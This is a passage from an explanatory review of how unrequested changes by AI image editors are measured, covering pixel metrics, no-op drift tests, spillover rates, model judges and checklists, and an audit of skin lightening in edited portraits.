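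The object's outline in the source can be too small. If the user wants a longer word on a sign, the new letters will extend past the old outline. *MULTITEXTEDIT* (2026), a benchmark for editing text in images, therefore combines the text's outline in the source with its outline in a reference result, then enlarges the combined mask slightly. *ConserveEdit* (2026) also excludes the target's shadow from the background it scores.

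Enlarging the edit region means that any damage in the added border goes unmeasured. For example, a box of 200 by 200 pixels that grows by 50 pixels on each side covers 2.25 times its original area.

Even a well-drawn region only roughly separates entailed changes from unrequested ones. Switching on a lamp entails new light on the far wall, which a score for the area outside the region would count as damage. The score also misses unrequested changes within the edited object, such as a change in its shape.

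The output may also be shifted a few pixels from the source. Qian and colleagues match distinctive points in the two pictures and warp the output back into place before comparing them. Without this step, a tiny shift could outweigh everything else in the score. But the correction hides the shift, which would matter to a forensic examiner who measures positions.

### PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS

Most studies compare the remaining pixels with one or more of three standard measures. *Peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR) starts from the mean squared error,

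MSE = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the brightness values of the same pixel in the source and the output, and N is the number of values compared. It then puts the error on a logarithmic scale:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE).

The score is in decibels, and higher is better. Cutting the squared error to a tenth adds 10 decibels, and identical pictures have an infinite score. *One Evaluation Is Enough* (2026) gives the same formula with 1 in place of 255², because it scales brightness from 0 to 1.

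PSNR does not depend on where the errors are or what the affected pixels depict, so it has the same weakness as the pixel measure in Meding and Sorge's pistol example.

The *structural similarity index* (SSIM) compares small windows of the two pictures instead of single pixels. For each pair of windows,

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)],

where μ is a window's average brightness, σ² is its variance, σₓᵧ is the covariance between the two windows, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero, usually 6.5 and 58.5. The final score is the average over all windows, with 1 for identical pictures. The covariance term is high when light and dark areas fall in the same places, so SSIM responds more to a changed pattern than to a change in overall brightness.

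This makes SSIM very sensitive to position. The stripes in the forensic example alternate between 40 and 60. If they shift sideways by one pixel, each window still has an average of 50 and a variance of 100, but every light stripe now lies where a dark one was, so the covariance is −100. SSIM falls to about −0.55 and PSNR to 22 decibels, although few viewers would see any difference. *When Text-to-Image Helps Editing* (2026) notes that SSIM falls sharply under small movements, rotations and changes of scale that leave a picture looking the same. *Real In, Real Out* (2026) notes that in pictures of text, both PSNR and SSIM are sensitive to the smoothing along the edges of letters.

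*Learned perceptual image patch similarity* (LPIPS) is meant to come closer to human vision. A neural network trained to recognise objects processes both pictures, and the measure compares the network's internal features. *Omni IIE Bench* (2026) describes it as a weighted distance between features from several layers:

LPIPS = Σₗ 1/(HₗWₗ) Σₕ,𝓌 ‖ aₗ ⊙ (Fₗ(x) − Fₗ(y)) ‖².

Here Fₗ is the set of features at layer l, Hₗ and Wₗ are the height and width of that layer's grid, aₗ is a set of learned weights, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Identical pictures score 0, and higher scores mean a bigger difference.

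LPIPS tolerates small shifts better than the other two, but it also averages over the whole area. Its weights come from people's judgements of how alike two image patches look, and two patches can look alike while meaning different things. "Suboxone" and a line of gibberish in the same typeface have much the same texture, so replacing the word with the gibberish might barely raise the score.

### Why researchers separate the regions

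If researchers apply these measures to the whole image, an editor that does nothing gets a perfect score. *Balancing Preservation and Modification* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows how badly this can distort a comparison. It uses each measure to score three candidates for the same request: a good edit, the original picture with random noise added, and a new picture generated from the text alone. The table shows how often each candidate got the best score on each measure.

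| Measure | Original with noise | New picture from the text | Good edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance from the source | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| LPIPS | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| CLIPScore, the match between picture and text | 4% | 83% | 13% |
| BPM | 12% | 1% | 87% |

BPM (Balancing Preservation Modification) is the paper's own measure. A language model reads the instruction and names the object before and after the edit. Other software then finds the object in both pictures, and the two outlines together form the edit region. Inside this region, BPM checks whether the object changed as requested. Outside it, the preservation score is 1 minus the pixel distance between source and output. BPM also checks the object's size and position, then combines the results.

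The whole-image measures predictably failed because they score similarity to the source, so the candidate most like the source scores highest. The test therefore supports separating the regions, but it is weaker evidence that BPM can judge side effects. Li and colleagues also asked people to rate preservation separately and checked how often each measure ranked two edits in the same order as the raters did. Restricting the pixel distance to the area outside the edit region raised agreement from 81.6% to 82.9% in one comparison and from 74.3% to 75.7% in another, and left it at 89.3% in a third. Separating the regions stops an editor from scoring well by leaving the image unchanged, but it does little to bring the pixel distance closer to human judgement.

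Qian and colleagues score edit success and preservation separately, which shows the trade-off between them. OneDiffusion had the best preservation scores of the ten models, with an SSIM of 0.96 outside the mask, but completed only 30% of the edits. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1, then new, completed 85% but had an SSIM of 0.57. Its mean squared error was 3,952, equivalent to every brightness value outside the mask being wrong by 63 levels.

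GPT-Image-1 ranked eighth out of ten for preservation by SSIM, but third by the CLIP similarity of the areas outside the mask. CLIP is a model that turns pictures and text into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for related content. Qian and colleagues conclude that GPT-Image-1 preserved what the pictures showed better than their exact appearance. That may be right, but CLIP similarity summarises a large area in one comparison, so a changed name on a badge might hardly affect it.

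Their main preservation score is the squared error outside the mask, rescaled so that the best result in the benchmark gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Adding one much worse output to the benchmark would therefore raise almost every other score, even though none of the images had improved.

Qian and colleagues compared the measures with human ratings of 100 edits by nine models, not including GPT-Image-1. The rank correlations ranged from 0.83 for squared error to 0.95 for CLIP, where 1 would mean that the measure and the raters put the models in the same order. These correlations are high, but they describe the order of nine models averaged over many pictures, so a measure that ranks models well can still miss an important change, such as an altered face, in a single photograph.

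### No-op edits as a control

A high distance outside the edit region does not show whether the request caused the change. The editor may alter every picture it processes, whatever the user asks for. A no-op edit can show whether it does. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do DiT Editors Drift?*, define the ideal result as

T(x) = x,

where x is the source and T is the editor with a no-op instruction. Any difference between T(x) and x is a change that the editor makes without a reason in the request. They used ten instructions, including "Make no edits" and an empty prompt, in case the wording affected the result.

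For an editor that works on latents, they split the difference into two parts:

E(D(G(z))) − z = [G(z) − z] + [E(D(G(z))) − G(z)].

Here z is the source latent, G is the generating network, and D and E are the autoencoder's decoder and encoder. The first bracket is the change made by the generating network, and the second is the error from decoding the result to pixels and encoding it again.

Wang and colleagues ran ten no-op edits in a row on each of 120 images, using each output as the next source. Depending on the kind of image, the average LPIPS distance from the original ranged from 0.36 to 0.56 for FLUX.2, from 0.59 to 0.66 for Seedream 4.0, and from 0.69 to 0.82 for Qwen Image 2.0. Ten rounds exaggerate the change a user would see after one edit, but they make small, consistent errors easier to measure.

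The generating network seems to be the main cause of drift. Libman and colleagues repeated the test with FLUX.2 and measured an LPIPS of 0.41 after ten rounds. When they passed the latent directly from one round to the next, without decoding it to pixels and re-encoding it, the LPIPS fell only to 0.34. Wang and colleagues found that the network mainly causes drift in broad features such as colour and overall structure, while the autoencoder affects fine detail more.

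The test set-up can also contribute to the measured drift. SD3-UE, an older open editor, averaged about 0.88 in Wang and colleagues' ten-round test. After Libman and colleagues corrected the way the software decoded its images, the figure was 0.48, so the model probably didn't cause all of the drift in the higher figure.

No-op edits can change content too. In *Banana100*, Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Nano Banana Pro for an exact replica of a picture, then for a replica of the replica, and so on for 100 steps. One picture was a grid of portraits of a cartoon character whose eyes contained red, orange, purple and blue. By the second step the model no longer reproduced the colours exactly, and soon only red and blue remained. Visible damage typically began after about five to ten steps. All the starting pictures were AI-generated and none showed a realistic human face,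 so the results may differ for ordinary photographs.

The same experiment shows why measuring preservation requires the source image. Some quality measures use only the output. The score from one of them, BRISQUE, improved from 34.1 to −9.8 (lower is better) over 20 replications of a picture, even though the picture had become severely noisy. Tang and colleagues tried 23 measures of this type, and only two consistently detected the damage.

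A no-op run is most useful when compared with a real edit of the same picture. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) made this comparison to study how an AI model answers questions about pictures. The researchers used an AI editor to remove one object from each of 500 images, and also ran the same editor on the same images with an instruction to preserve them. The model's answer changed for 9.4% of the images after the removal and for 3.6% after the no-op edit. Without the no-op run, the researchers might have attributed all the changed answers to the missing objects.

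Subtracting the no-op result from the result of a real edit gives only a rough estimate of the request's effect, because the two kinds of change interact, as Wang and colleagues warn. The subtraction is useful for diagnosing an editor but not for grading it, because a change the editor would have made with no request is still a side effect for the user, such as when a portrait loses the colour of the person's eyes.

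### How EditSpilloverProbe counts changes

*Edit Spillover as a Probe* (Li and Chu, 2026) studies changes outside the edit region that seem related to the request. Its main example is a photograph of a noodle shop. The instruction was to change the sign from "Old Wang Noodle House" to "Xinhua Bookstore". The editor also changed "Old Wang Special Noodles" to "Xinhua Special Noodles" on a distant menu, which was outside the edit box and not mentioned in the instruction.

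Their method, EditSpilloverProbe, has four steps.

1. Convert the source and output to greyscale and blur both slightly, with a Gaussian blur of 2.0 pixels, to suppress noise from JPEG compression.
2. Mark every pixel outside the box whose brightness differs by more than 15 levels out of 255.
3. Join neighbouring marked pixels into regions and discard any region smaller than 100 pixels.
4. Classify each remaining region by its distance from the box and its similarity to what the box contains.

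The main result is the spill rate:

spill rate = marked pixels outside the box / all pixels outside the box.

A region counts as near if its centre is less than 1.5 box diagonals from the centre of the box. It counts as similar if the CLIP similarity between the region and the contents of the box is above 0.80. The two tests give four classes.

| | Similarity of 0.80 or less | Similarity above 0.80 |
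|---|---|---|
| Near the box | Spatial | Mixed |
| Far from the box | Random | Semantic |

Li and Chu tested five editors on 200 pictures containing Chinese text, mostly phone screenshots, receipts and street scenes.

| Editor | Spill rate | SSIM outside the box | Changed regions per image | Semantic regions per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | 11.46% | 0.869 | 89.0 | 27.8 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 11.12% | 0.864 | 240.8 | 64.3 |
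| FireRed | 7.55% | 0.901 | 79.6 | 29.0 |
| WanX 2.6 | 6.92% | 0.894 | 104.5 | 36.2 |
| Qwen-2511 | 3.49% | 0.942 | 40.2 | 16.3 |

The spill rate is easy to interpret as an area, and the threefold gap between the best and worst editors is too large to dismiss as noise. However, the scores do not carry over to other test sets. *SR-Edit* (2026) reports an SSIM of 0.87 outside the edit region for Qwen-Image-Edit on the PIE-Bench benchmark, compared with 0.942 here.

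The number of regions may partly depend on picture size. Seedream's changes covered 438,224 pixels per image and Nano Banana's covered 116,197, but their spill rates were almost equal, so Seedream's pictures probably had nearly four times as many pixels. A minimum region size of 100 pixels removes fewer specks from a larger picture, so Seedream would have more regions even if the visible damage were the same.

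The method can miss some important changes entirely. Greyscale conversion commonly uses 30% of the red value, 59% of the green and 11% of the blue. A red of (200, 0, 0) and a green of (0, 102, 0) both come out at about 60, so turning a red coat green might add nothing to the spill rate. Blurring can also hide changes to thin lettering. A line one pixel wide and 70 levels darker than the paper is only about 14 levels darker after the blur, so erasing it would go undetected. Li and Chu acknowledge that pixel differences can miss changes in what text says, and suggest using text-recognition software to find them.

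### Does spillover show understanding?

Li and Chu argue that semantic spillover is evidence that an editor understands how things in the world relate to each other. Such an editor might update a shop's name on both its sign and its menu. They point out that the changed area falls steeply with distance from the box, as they would expect if the edit were simply leaking into its surroundings. But the share of regions with high similarity stays roughly constant, at between 39% and 53% for Nano Banana. They call this direct evidence that the editors change distant things because those things are related to the target.

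The choice of cut-off weakens this evidence. Pairs of text pieces in these pictures had an average CLIP similarity of about 0.78, since printed words look alike. Li and Chu chose 0.80 because it was close to the median, so about half of all the changed regions would count as similar whatever the editor understood. If similarity were unrelated to distance, that share would be about the same near the box and far from it, which is close to what they found.

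The ratio of semantic to spatial regions depends heavily on the cut-off. For Nano Banana, it is 8.38 at a cut-off of 0.70 but 0.21 at 0.90. Li and Chu reply that the order of the five editors stays the same. This is nearly true, although Seedream overtakes Nano Banana at 0.70. A stable order suggests that the editors differ in where their changes fall, but it does not show that understanding explains the difference.

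The count of semantic regions doesn't clearly support their ranking either. They set aside Seedream's high count as mostly noise and say that Nano Banana then shows the strongest understanding, but in their own results WanX and FireRed both have more semantic regions per image than Nano Banana.

A better test would also measure the text that stayed the same. If 80% of the changed regions were similar to the target but only 50% of the unchanged ones were, the editor would be changing related text more often than unrelated text. A no-op run, with no new shop name to write, would also help. If the menu still changed, the edit to the sign could not be the reason.

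In the noodle shop example, the new name must have influenced the distant text, because an editor is very unlikely to write "Xinhua" on a menu by chance. But this is a strange example of understanding the world, since bookshops do not usually sell special noodles. The editor may just have replaced one name with another wherever it appeared.

The user asked only for a new sign, so the change to the menu was unrequested even if the editor understood the connection. It was not an entailed change either. A bookshop sign above a noodle menu looks odd, but changing the name on the menu doesn't fix this, because it is still a noodle menu. In a news photograph, altering the menu would add a second false statement about the shop.

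Li and Chu suggest that developers should not suppress all spillover of this kind, because it can make a picture more consistent. For an advertisement or a film set, the user might want every sign and menu to match. The editor could offer the menu change as a separate step, as with the pimple in a portrait.

### A phone, a gun and a brighter background

Suppose a picture is 1024 by 1024 pixels and the edit box is 200 by 200. The area outside the box contains

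1,048,576 − 40,000 = 1,008,576 pixels.

Somewhere in this area, a man is holding a phone that takes up 30 by 30 pixels, and the editor turns it into a gun. Ignoring the slight effect of the blur, the spill rate is at most

900 / 1,008,576 ≈ 0.09%.

The spill rate could be lower still, because a black phone and a black gun share many dark pixels. In another output, the phone is intact but everything outside the box is 16 levels brighter. Blurring does not alter a uniform shift, and 16 is above the threshold of 15, so every pixel outside the box counts as changed and the spill rate is 100%. If the shift had been 15 levels, the spill rate would have been zero.

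PSNR and SSIM give the same order. The table assumes that every pixel of the phone changes by 100 levels and that the rest of the picture is medium grey, with a brightness of about 120.

| Change outside the box | Spill rate | PSNR | SSIM | Under the professional rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone becomes a gun | 0.09% | 38.6 dB | About 0.998 | Content change, forbidden in news and science |
| Everything 16 levels brighter | 100% | 24.0 dB | About 0.992 | Tonal adjustment, often acceptable |

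The SSIM figure for the gun is already pessimistic because it uses a score of 0 for every 11-pixel-wide window that touches the phone, but those windows make up only 0.16% of the total. An LPIPS figure can't be calculated with simple arithmetic because LPIPS requires running a neural network, but it also averages over the whole area and could dilute a change to a small object in the same way.

The professional rules rank the two changes in the opposite order. A scientific journal would allow the same shift across a whole figure if nothing clipped to white. The earlier news profile gives tone a tolerance of 3 and a weight of 2, so the penalty for the brighter background would be about 6.5 points. Replacing an object completely has a distance of 100, so with a weight of 10 the penalty for the gun would be 1,000 points.

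A developer can still use the spill rate to check whether a new version of an editor leaves more of the picture alone, but the rate doesn't measure how severe the changes are. Reporting the worst part of the picture as well as the average would help a little. If the phone fell within a single tile of 32 by 32 pixels, that tile would have a PSNR of about 9 decibels, far worse than the 24 decibels of a brightened tile. However, a tile of leaves redrawn in a different arrangement could score just as badly as the gun, because none of these formulas takes into account what the pixels depict.

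## Judging whether a change matters

A person who compares the two pictures of the man with the phone sees immediately that the edit has given him a weapon. To judge thousands of edits this way, researchers either pay people to compare pictures or use a *model judge*, a vision-language model that receives the source, the instruction and the output and returns a score or a verdict. Both methods can take into account what the pixels depict, but both also miss changes. Model judges have been much better at checking the requested change than at noticing unrequested ones.

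### What people notice

Yosef, Yanuka and colleagues (2025), in *EditInspector*, collected human judgements of 783 edits from an existing dataset, MagicBrush. Three annotators, who had passed a paid qualification test, examined each edit and filled in a template with five parts:

1. **Accuracy:** whether the edit followed the instruction and met expectations. One of the four options was "Accurate, But Unexpected".
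2. **Context:** how the edit clashed with the scene or with common sense, if it did.
3. **Technical precision:** flaws such as blur or low resolution.
4. **Artefacts:** unintended distortions, marked as significant, mild or absent.
5. **Differences:** a written description of everything that had changed. Annotators corrected an automatic description of the main change and added the rest.

By majority vote, the annotators rated 77% of the edits accurate but unexpected and only 8% simply accurate. Significant artefacts appeared in 38%. The annotators listed six differences per edit on average, so a typical edit included several changes besides the main one.

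Yosef and colleagues tested vision-language models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same task. GPT-4o did best on the yes-or-no question about significant artefacts, answering correctly 65.7% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The models listed between 1 and 3.1 differences per edit on average. Even the best two, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL, found only 12% of the differences that people had listed, although the matching was lenient and ignored details such as an object's colour.

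About 60% of the differences these two models reported matched nothing the annotators had written. Yosef and colleagues call them hallucinations, but some may be real changes that the annotators overlooked. Newer models would probably do better on all of these tasks, so the scores are a poor guide to how well today's judges perform.

### From two pictures to a score

Baraldi, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2025), in *What Changed?*, split the job into parts. Their system, DICE (Difference Coherence Estimator), uses two specially trained copies of Idefics3, an open vision-language model. It would work as follows on the earlier picture of a speaker in front of a lamp post.

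1. **Find the differences.** The first model, the difference detector, receives the source and the output but not the instruction, so that the requested edit cannot bias the search. It draws a box around each object that changed.
2. **Describe each one.** The detector labels every box as an addition, a removal or an edit, and names the object, for example "REMOVE: lamp post".
3. **Decide whether the instruction covers it.** The second model, the coherence estimator, receives the instruction, the description and both pictures, with the box drawn in. It answers yes or no and gives a reason. In one of the published examples, the request was to remove a dog and the detected change was a missing frisbee, so the estimator answered no.
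4. **Score the rest.** DICE reports the share of the picture's area that contains rejected differences.

Baraldi and colleagues first trained the detector on 118,000 pairs of similar real photographs to list the objects that appeared in only one of the two. They then trained it on 97,000 pairs in which other software had erased, replaced or recoloured objects, or had changed nothing. They left out the outputs of instruction-based editors because a detector trained on a few such editors might not work on others. They trained the estimator on only 116 edits that people had labelled.

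Finding the differences proved much harder than judging them. On a test set of 800 edits, the estimator agreed with the human labels 85.4% of the time when it was given the correct boxes. The detector scored 22.3 out of 100 for average precision, which rises with accurate boxes and falls with false ones. It scored 40.1 when a box only had to overlap the correct one by half. mPLUG-Owl3, another model that Baraldi and colleagues trained, judged differences slightly better than DICE, with 85.9% agreement, but scored only 5.2 at finding them.

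Ten people also rated the outputs of five older editors on 200 requests, using five-point scales. DICE ranked the editors by unwanted changes in the same order as people did, except that two neighbouring editors were swapped. But it missed many changes. It detected no difference in 44% of InstructPix2Pix's outputs, while people's ratings implied that 22% were unchanged.

The fourth step has the same weakness as the spill rate, because it counts only the area of each difference and not what DICE found there. The detector might not even report a phone that became a gun, because its second training stage excluded objects that covered less than 3% of the picture. In an image of 1024 by 1024 pixels, that is about 31,000 pixels, or 35 times the size of the phone in the earlier example.

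DICE has no category for entailed changes either. The estimator's prompt, printed in the supplement to *What Changed?*, accepts a difference only if it is "100% compatible" with the request. An editor that correctly removed a lamp post and its shadow might therefore lose marks for the missing shadow. A third answer, "required by the request", would fix this if the judge also had to explain why the edit would look wrong without the change.

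Mistakes also carry over from one step to the next. When an editor correctly turned a dog brown, the detector described the result as a "beige puppy", and the estimator rejected the edit.

### Judges that mainly check the request

In the supplement, Baraldi and colleagues also tested whether a list of differences helps other judges. They asked two general models to rate edits, with and without the relevant differences from DICE, and compared the models' ratings with human ratings. In the table, 100 would be a perfect correlation.

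| Judge | What it rated | Without DICE's differences | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | Background preservation | 13.9 | 36.2 |
| Gemma3-27B | Following the instruction | 31.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Background preservation | 20.1 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Following the instruction | 67.7 | 67.9 |

Qwen2.5-VL's ratings of whether the edit had followed the instruction tracked people's ratings fairly well, so the model was clearly able to compare two pictures. But its ratings of preservation were only weakly related to people's. Baraldi and colleagues suggest that models used as judges may mainly assess whether the requested change happened and miss other changes.

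The large gains on preservation fit this explanation but do not prove it. For those ratings, the judges received only the differences that DICE had already rejected, so DICE had done part of the judging as well as the searching. Giving the judges a list of all the differences would better test whether they only needed to know where to look. Even with these gains, a correlation of 37 is weak.

Liu, Weingord and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in a later study, *Human-Aligned MLLM Judges for Fine-Grained Image Editing Evaluation*, but described their results more favourably. They had GPT-5-mini score 100 edits by OpenAI's gpt-image-1 on 12 factors, each from 1 to 7. Three factors concern preservation: unchanged regions, overall consistency and identity. Twenty-five people each rated 20 edits, giving five human ratings per edit.

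Liu and colleagues report strong alignment between the judge and people, mainly because their average scores were close. For identity, people gave an average of 5.3 and the judge 6.5. Close averages don't show that the judge can tell a good edit from a bad one, since a judge that gave every picture 5.3 would match the human average exactly.

The correlations across individual pictures are much less encouraging. Depending on the prompt, they ranged from −0.07 to 0.15 for identity, from 0.24 to 0.42 for unchanged regions, and from 0.38 to 0.59 for whether the edit matched the instruction. Liu and colleagues also checked whether the judge ranked the same edit higher as people did in pairs that people had rated more than two points apart. Across all factors, it agreed with them on 40% to 52% of the pairs, when random agreement would be 50%.

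The wording of the questions affected how often the judge agreed with people. The most detailed prompt explained what to examine for each factor and when to give a high or low score. For unchanged regions, the judge chose the same edit as people in 64% of the pairs with this prompt, compared with 45% when the prompt had only a one-sentence question for each factor. The added detail didn't help with every factor, but this result is a reason to ask judges about particular things instead of preservation in general.

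### Rubrics and checklists

Defining the possible failures can make the questions more specific. *DLEBench* (Hong, Ai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,889 samples, does this for edits to small objects. According to the paper's summary, the targets cover 1% to 10% of the image, but in its detailed statistics most cover less than 1%.

DLEBench uses the term *over-modification* for edits that change the right object as requested but also alter details of it that should have stayed the same. For example, a user might ask for a T-shirt in another colour and get a hoodie. In another example, an editor turned a red bus yellow as requested but also changed the text on its windows.

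A second scale covers everything except the target. It has four levels: perfect consistency, a single anomaly, multiple anomalies, and scene collapse, where the setting or artistic style has changed completely. Changes that affect only the overall lighting or grain do not count as anomalies, so the scale separates content from tone much as the news rules do. But it gives every anomaly the same weight, so a cup that changed colour would count the same as a stranger who appeared in the background.

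*From Evaluation to Evolution* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) introduces *WeGenEditBench*, a benchmark of 2,740 editing tasks, each with its own checklist. Its builders fix the checklist items before scoring any output and use the same ones for every editor. A checklist for editing a single image usually has 6 to 10 items, based on the instruction and the source. The judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, must deduct between 0 and 5 points for each item and give a visual reason. It then scores the edit on carrying out the request, preservation, visual quality and any skills specific to the task.

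An edit with a high overall score can still fail on separate items. GPT-Image-2, a recent OpenAI editor, produced 644 single-image edits that scored at least 4 out of 5 overall. Of these, 315 (48.9%) scored 2 or lower on at least one item. Among edits that scored at least 4.5 overall, the share was still 31.3%. Some of these low scores reflect requested changes that the editor failed to make, so the figures are not rates of side effects.

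The formula for combining the scores helps explain the discrepancy. For single images, it is

overall = 0.6 × request + 0.2 × preservation + 0.2 × quality − penalty,

where the penalty covers failures in the task-specific skills. An edit with 5 for the request, 0 for preservation and 5 for quality would score 3 + 0 + 1 = 4 if it had no penalty. It could therefore count as a high-scoring edit despite having the lowest possible preservation score. And if a checklist has no preservation items at all, the edit automatically gets 5 for preservation.

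### A checklist based on the professional rules

With a checklist drawn from the rules of news, science and forensics, a judge would answer a separate question about each important thing in the source. Severity would be decided only after the judge had answered. If the lamp post picture showed the speaker holding a phone in front of an audience, the judge would answer separate questions about the speaker, the phone and the audience.

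| Attribute | Question | News | Scientific measurement | Family album |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Does the speaker have the same face, expression and marks on the skin? | Reject | Reject | Serious |
| Text | What does the badge say in each picture? | Reject | Reject | Usually minor |
| Counts | How many people are in the front row of each picture? | Reject | Reject | Serious if a relative is missing |
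| Objects | What is the speaker holding in each picture? | Reject | Reject | Depends on the object |
| Tone | Did the colours or brightness change, and would one adjustment to the whole picture explain it? | Acceptable within normal toning | Reject unless the author can state the adjustment | Usually minor |

The last three columns are a simple version of the weights and tolerances described earlier. The judge never sees them, so disputes about whether the name changed stay separate from disputes about whether the change matters.

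DLEBench's scale would sometimes rank edits differently from a news editor. An edit that changed only the speaker's name would score better than one that recoloured two cups on a table, because it would have a single anomaly rather than multiple anomalies. The identity question in Liu and colleagues' study covers people, animals and objects together, so a judge might give a high score to a picture that preserved a face perfectly but replaced the phone with a gun.

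The questions about text and counts ask for facts rather than ratings, so the answers are easier to check. The judge could transcribe the badge from each picture in a separate run, and an ordinary program could then compare the letters. If the judge were given both pictures at once, the name in one might lead it to misread "MARTIMEX" in the other as "MARTINEZ". DICE hides the instruction from its detector for a similar reason.

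A checklist based on the source image cannot cover everything an editor might add. For example, questions about the front row of a hall won't reveal a new person at the back. The checklist therefore also needs an open search for differences, like the first step of DICE. The judge would then decide whether each difference found by the checklist or the search was requested, entailed or neither.

### Missed changes and false alarms

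Small changes are a problem for any checklist, because a judge can miss them and answer even a precise question wrongly. In one DLEBench example, an editor instructed to turn a blue dustpan red also changed the dustpan's shape. Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-4.1 both called the edit flawless. In another example, people found several anomalies, while Gemini-3-Pro found one and GPT-4.1 found none.

Hong and colleagues improved the judge's agreement with people by giving it tools to locate objects, zoom in, and show where pixels differ. Agreement was higher still when people had marked the target object in advance, but this adds manual work for every source image.

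One of the tools enlarges the cropped details with Real-ESRGAN, an AI upscaler that might turn a smudged letter in the output into a correct one before the judge sees it. Enlarging the crops without AI would be safer for checking text and faces.

Longer checklists also produce more false alarms. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a change on 2% of questions, and its errors are independent. On a perfect edit with 30 questions, the chance of at least one false alarm is

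1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%.

A newspaper that automatically rejected any picture with a reported content change would then discard nearly half of its faultless edits. It would do better to have a person check each reported change, which is faster than comparing the whole picture but still costs money.

### When people disagree

Human judgements are the usual standard for testing judges, but people do not always agree either. In EditInspector, average agreement between annotators was 80% to 86%, depending on the question, and all three gave the same answer for only 42% to 57% of the edits. Four annotators for DLEBench agreed much more closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement) of 0.90 for following the instruction and 0.92 for consistency.

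The two sets of figures use different measures, so they are not directly comparable, but DLEBench's clearer definitions probably helped its annotators agree. Whether exactly one object changed is less a matter of opinion than whether an artefact is mild or significant. The annotators had also discussed unclear cases in 100 practice outputs. Some of their agreement comes from a rule to ignore purely tonal changes, which would not suit western blots.

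WeGenEditBench offers less evidence about its judge's accuracy. Three experts checked a random 10% of the tasks and corrected faulty checklists, and the judge then rescored the affected edits. WeGenEditBench states that this audit cannot provide an error rate or a measure of agreement. The finding that 48.9% of high-scoring edits had a serious failure therefore depends on a judge whose reliability is unknown.

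### Judges and editors with the same blind spots

A judge may also miss the changes that editors tend to make. For example, a model that has trouble telling two dustpan shapes apart could alter the shape while editing and then overlook the change while judging. In DLEBench, Gemini-3-Pro produced the reference images, served as the judge, and ranked first among the ten editors. People did check the reference images, and Gemini-3-Pro may have ranked first because it was the best editor.

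WeGenEditBench's judge, Google's Gemini, ranked OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 above Google's Nano Banana Pro for single images, so it did not obviously favour Google. But it could still have missed the same kinds of small change in both editors' outputs.

A second checker that works differently can help. Yosef and colleagues built one that detects drops in object-recognition software's confidence about things near the edit. It scored 64% on significant artefacts, about the same as GPT-4o's 65.7%, but the two often made mistakes on different edits. Always choosing the checker that was right would have raised the score to 86.8%. The expected figure would be about 88% if their errors were unrelated, so the two seem to have had few weaknesses in common. In practice, nobody always knows which checker is right, but a newspaper could have a person review every edit on which they disagree.

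Planted changes would test a judge more directly. Someone could use conventional software to alter one letter on a badge, remove one person from a crowd or reshape one object, then ask the judge to compare the copy with the source. Because the tester knows what changed, they can measure how often the judge misses each kind and size of change. Pairs of identical pictures show how often the judge reports a change that isn't there. If the judge caught nearly every missing person but only half of the altered letters, the newspaper would know to have someone read the badges.

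## What current editors change, and what reduces it

Under news rules, changing how a person looks is among the most serious alterations to a picture. Seo, Hong and colleagues measured how often three open editors do this without being asked (*Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, 2026).

### The portrait audit

The audit used 84 portraits from FairFace, a public collection of faces labelled by race, gender and age, with one portrait for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age bands. Each of the three editors received every portrait with each of 20 instructions, which gave 84 × 20 × 3 = 5,040 edited pictures. Ten instructions asked for an occupation, such as a senior executive, a cleaner or a fashion model. The other ten mostly suggested some vulnerability, such as using a wheelchair or receiving free meals. No instruction mentioned race, skin colour or gender, so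 any change in these was unrequested.

Two model judges, Gemini 3.0 Flash Preview and GPT-5-mini, scored each output from 1 to 5 for the success of the edit and for changes in skin tone, race, gender and age. Seo and colleagues averaged the two scores if they differed by at most one point. Otherwise they used Gemini's score and flagged the picture for human review.

| Editor | Request mostly or fully carried out | Request ignored or barely attempted | Apparent race changed, at least ambiguously |
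|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 92.0% | 6.2% | 13.4% |
| Step1X-Edit-v1p2 | 74.2% | 21.6% | 8.0% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 93.9% | 3.0% | 9.2% |

The judges rated skin as lighter than in the source in 62% to 71% of outputs, depending on the editor. The share was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black source portraits, 54% for East Asian ones and 44% for White ones. Apparent race changed in 14% of edits to Indian portraits and 1% of edits to White portraits. One editor, asked to turn a Black woman in her thirties into a chief executive, also changed her deep brown skin to a medium tan and altered the texture of her hair.

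Thirty people then rated 1,000 outputs, half from the main audit and half from a test of a remedy, with three ratings for each output. They saw much less lightening than the judges. On a scale where 3 means no change and 5 means much lighter, people's average ratings of the main audit's pictures were 3.18 to 3.22 across the three editors, while the judges' averages for the same pictures were 3.46 to 3.64. But people's ratings also differed significantly between portraits of different racial groups, and between White and non-White portraits. The human ratings were an important check because the judges' instructions stated the race of the person in the source, which might have influenced their scores.

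The audit included only 12 faces from each racial group, so its percentages are not estimates for all users. Some of the lightening may also come from a general brightening of the picture, since it affected many White portraits too. General brightening could also produce a gap between groups, because a gamma correction below 1 has a proportionally larger effect on dark pixels and light skin has less room to become lighter. Brightening would not explain a narrower nose or different hair, or why apparent race changed so much more often for Indian portraits than for White ones. A no-op edit of each portrait would show how much the editors lighten skin regardless of the request. Seo and colleagues recommend adding direct colour measurements.

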